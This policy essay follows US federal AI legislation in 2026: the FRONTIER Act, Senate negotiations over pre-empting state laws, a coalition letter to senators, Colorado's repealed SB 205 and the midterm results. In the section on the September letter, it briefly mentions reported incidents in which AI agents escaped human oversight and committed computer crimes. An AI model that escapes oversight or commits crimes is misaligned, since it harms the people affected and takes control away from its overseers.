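| Employers must tell applicants that software is screening them | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developers must publish summaries of their training data | Blocked | Blocked for three years | Probably allowed |
| Developers must test general-purpose models for racial bias | Blocked | Probably blocked for three years | Probably allowed |
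| The largest developers must publish plans for preventing catastrophe | Blocked | Replaced by a federal duty | Replaced by a federal duty, with no end date |

The revision changed whose state laws would be given up for a federal one. Under the June draft, existential-risk groups would have gained a federal law partly by giving up other groups' state laws. The FRONTIER Act would mainly replace their own, such as SB 53, with something stronger. Accountability groups would lose much less than under the June draft but still gain very little, and the new bill dropped the draft's provisions for workers.

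Several safety groups welcomed the new version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought it "very much a step in the right direction" but said some important issues still needed fixing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies how to audit AI companies, wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, also welcomed the bill.

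Trahan's office described this as praise from a "broad coalition", but none of the people it quoted represents a civil-rights group, a union or a consumer organisation. Since the office chose the quotations, it presumably had no praise from those groups to include. They may have been silent only because the narrower bill no longer concerned them.

ARI was more critical of the bill. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that pre-emption would start at once, while the market of private auditors would take years to develop. In the meantime, neither states nor auditors would be checking developers. He feared that loose drafting would let companies use the bill against state laws that protect patients and consumers. He also objected that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations, and that developers would still make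 the first decision on whether to release a risky model. Most of these are objections to the bill as existential-risk legislation. The one about patients and consumers concerns accountability work, and a group with ARI's donors could easily have left it out.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after that referral.

### The letter to the Senate

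Attention then moved to the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) describes their plan. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

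On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with three main demands. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They wanted independent audits of models to be mandatory before release. They also wanted Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed, rather than replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

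This letter is the fullest alliance so far between the two kinds of group on a federal law. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed, though neither had joined the earlier letters against pre-emption. So did Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports, which usually work on corporate power, democracy and unsafe products. The table shows how the membership changed over three of the letters:

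| Organisation | May 2025, against the ten-year ban | 18 June 2026, against the draft | September 2026, for federal standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Signed | – | Signed |
| ARI | Signed | – | Signed |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | Signed | Signed |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | Signed |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | – | Signed |
| Public Citizen | Signed | Signed | Signed |
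| Demand Progress | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Common Cause | – | Signed | Signed |
| Data & Society | Signed | Signed | – |
| AI Now Institute | – | Signed | – |
| UnidosUS (Latino civil rights) | Signed | Signed | – |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Signed | – | – |

As the letters' aim shifted from blocking a law to getting one enacted, existential-risk groups joined and the main civil-rights groups and AI ethics institutes dropped out. A gap in the table doesn't show that a group disagreed, though, since ARI and Consumer Reports both opposed pre-emption proposals in their own statements.

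The September letter probably explains this. Its signatories told senators that the most advanced systems pose "plausibly existential risks to humanity", and cited that summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. Public Citizen and Consumer Reports signed it, though many accountability campaigners would have mocked that sentence in 2023. But the standards and audits the signatories asked for concern advanced AI, so they would not cover a company that sells a simple scoring program to landlords, however biased the program was. The signatories said other measures also deserve attention, including whistleblower protection and safer chatbots for children, but did not mention discrimination or workers.

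Two months earlier, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), which represents more than 240 organisations, had sent House Democrats a very different list. It asked for mandatory bias testing, privacy protections and strong remedies. It also asked Congress to write disparate-impact liability into law. Under this kind of liability, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody intended it. The list's opposition to pre-emption was the only part that resembled anything in the September letter.

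Accountability groups therefore gained a good deal from the September alliance's demand for a floor, which would protect every state law on hiring, housing and health care, including future ones. Existential-risk groups gave something up by agreeing to it, because the negotiators were offering the strongest federal powers over AI that Congress had seriously considered, and pre-emption was part of the offer. Encode had praised the FRONTIER Act in July despite its permanent ceiling on state laws about catastrophic risk, but in September it asked for a floor. It is hard to tell how much of this was loyalty to its allies, since states had passed every binding American law on frontier models and groups worried about extinction had their own reasons to keep the states free to act.

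### Colorado and reciprocity

Accountability groups have now endorsed demands about catastrophic risk. The best test of whether existential-risk groups have supported accountability measures in return is Colorado's Senate Bill 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. Consumer Reports describes it as the first state law to set basic rules on accountability and transparency for AI in high-stakes decisions about housing, lending, medical care, insurance and employment. The law would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Someone rejected for a job partly because of an AI system could have asked for the reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed to a human.

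Colorado's law never took effect in its original form. Polis had openly expressed reservations when he signed it, and technology companies lobbied against it. In August 2025 legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. Trump singled it out for criticism in his executive order that December. In May 2026 the legislature repealed it and passed a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law keeps notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions, but drops the duty of care that made the original unusual. Much the same happened to SB 1047, whose duty of care also disappeared before a weaker bill could pass.

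Existential-risk groups did help to defend Colorado's right to have such a law. In the May 2025 letter, Encode and ARI told Congress that many state laws were designed to prevent algorithmic discrimination and that the ban would wipe them out. Towards Justice, the Bell Policy Center and the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, all from Colorado, also signed the letter. The ban would have made Colorado's law unenforceable for a decade.

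Consumer groups, unions and privacy organisations did most of the work of defending Colorado's law, and there is little sign that Encode, the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made it a priority. Neither the May 2025 letter nor the September 2026 letter mentions Colorado. By September the original law was gone, and the signatories could have asked Congress to restore protections such as its duty of care nationally.

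The Future of Life Institute has gone further on behalf of workers. In spring 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others wrote to Congress about employers' use of AI, warning that it could expose workers to discrimination and weaken their rights. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. Signing late took little effort, but it put an existential-risk group on record in favour of federal protections against discrimination at work, which the Declaration had left out.

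Some of this imbalance is ordinary specialisation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund knows little about employment law, and Colorado's campaigners would have added little to the drafting of SB 53. But allies can support each other with much less effort than running a campaign. Accountability groups contributed a signature and some of their credibility to the September letter, and existential-risk groups could have made an equivalent gesture by including a sentence on bias testing in it.

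### After the midterms

The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Some Democrats thought the plan was too weak. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

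During these talks, Cruz cancelled a committee session scheduled for before the August recess and said he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation. The committee had time for only one subject before the recess, and child safety was the more popular. If Cruz gave his real reason, a present harm took committee time away from catastrophic risk, the reverse of the distraction critics feared in 2023.

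In November, Democrats won control of the House and the Senate from January 2027. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, as Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* notes, so the new majority has no clear mandate on it. If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and House Democrats have already rejected one bargain that included pre-emption.

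Accountability groups should therefore have more influence over the next bill than they had over the last two. But President Trump can veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats towards lighter rules. The White House wants to stop states from regulating AI development, so Trump would probably sign only a bill that pre-empts such state laws.

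Civil-rights groups can wait longer than existential-risk groups. They can refuse such a bill, rely on state laws and older federal ones, and hope for a friendlier president in 2029. Someone who expects AI to escape human control within two or three years may think that 2029 is too late, and that a flawed federal law now is worth giving up the states' freedom to act. The existential-risk groups supported the states in September, but no bill was close to passing then.
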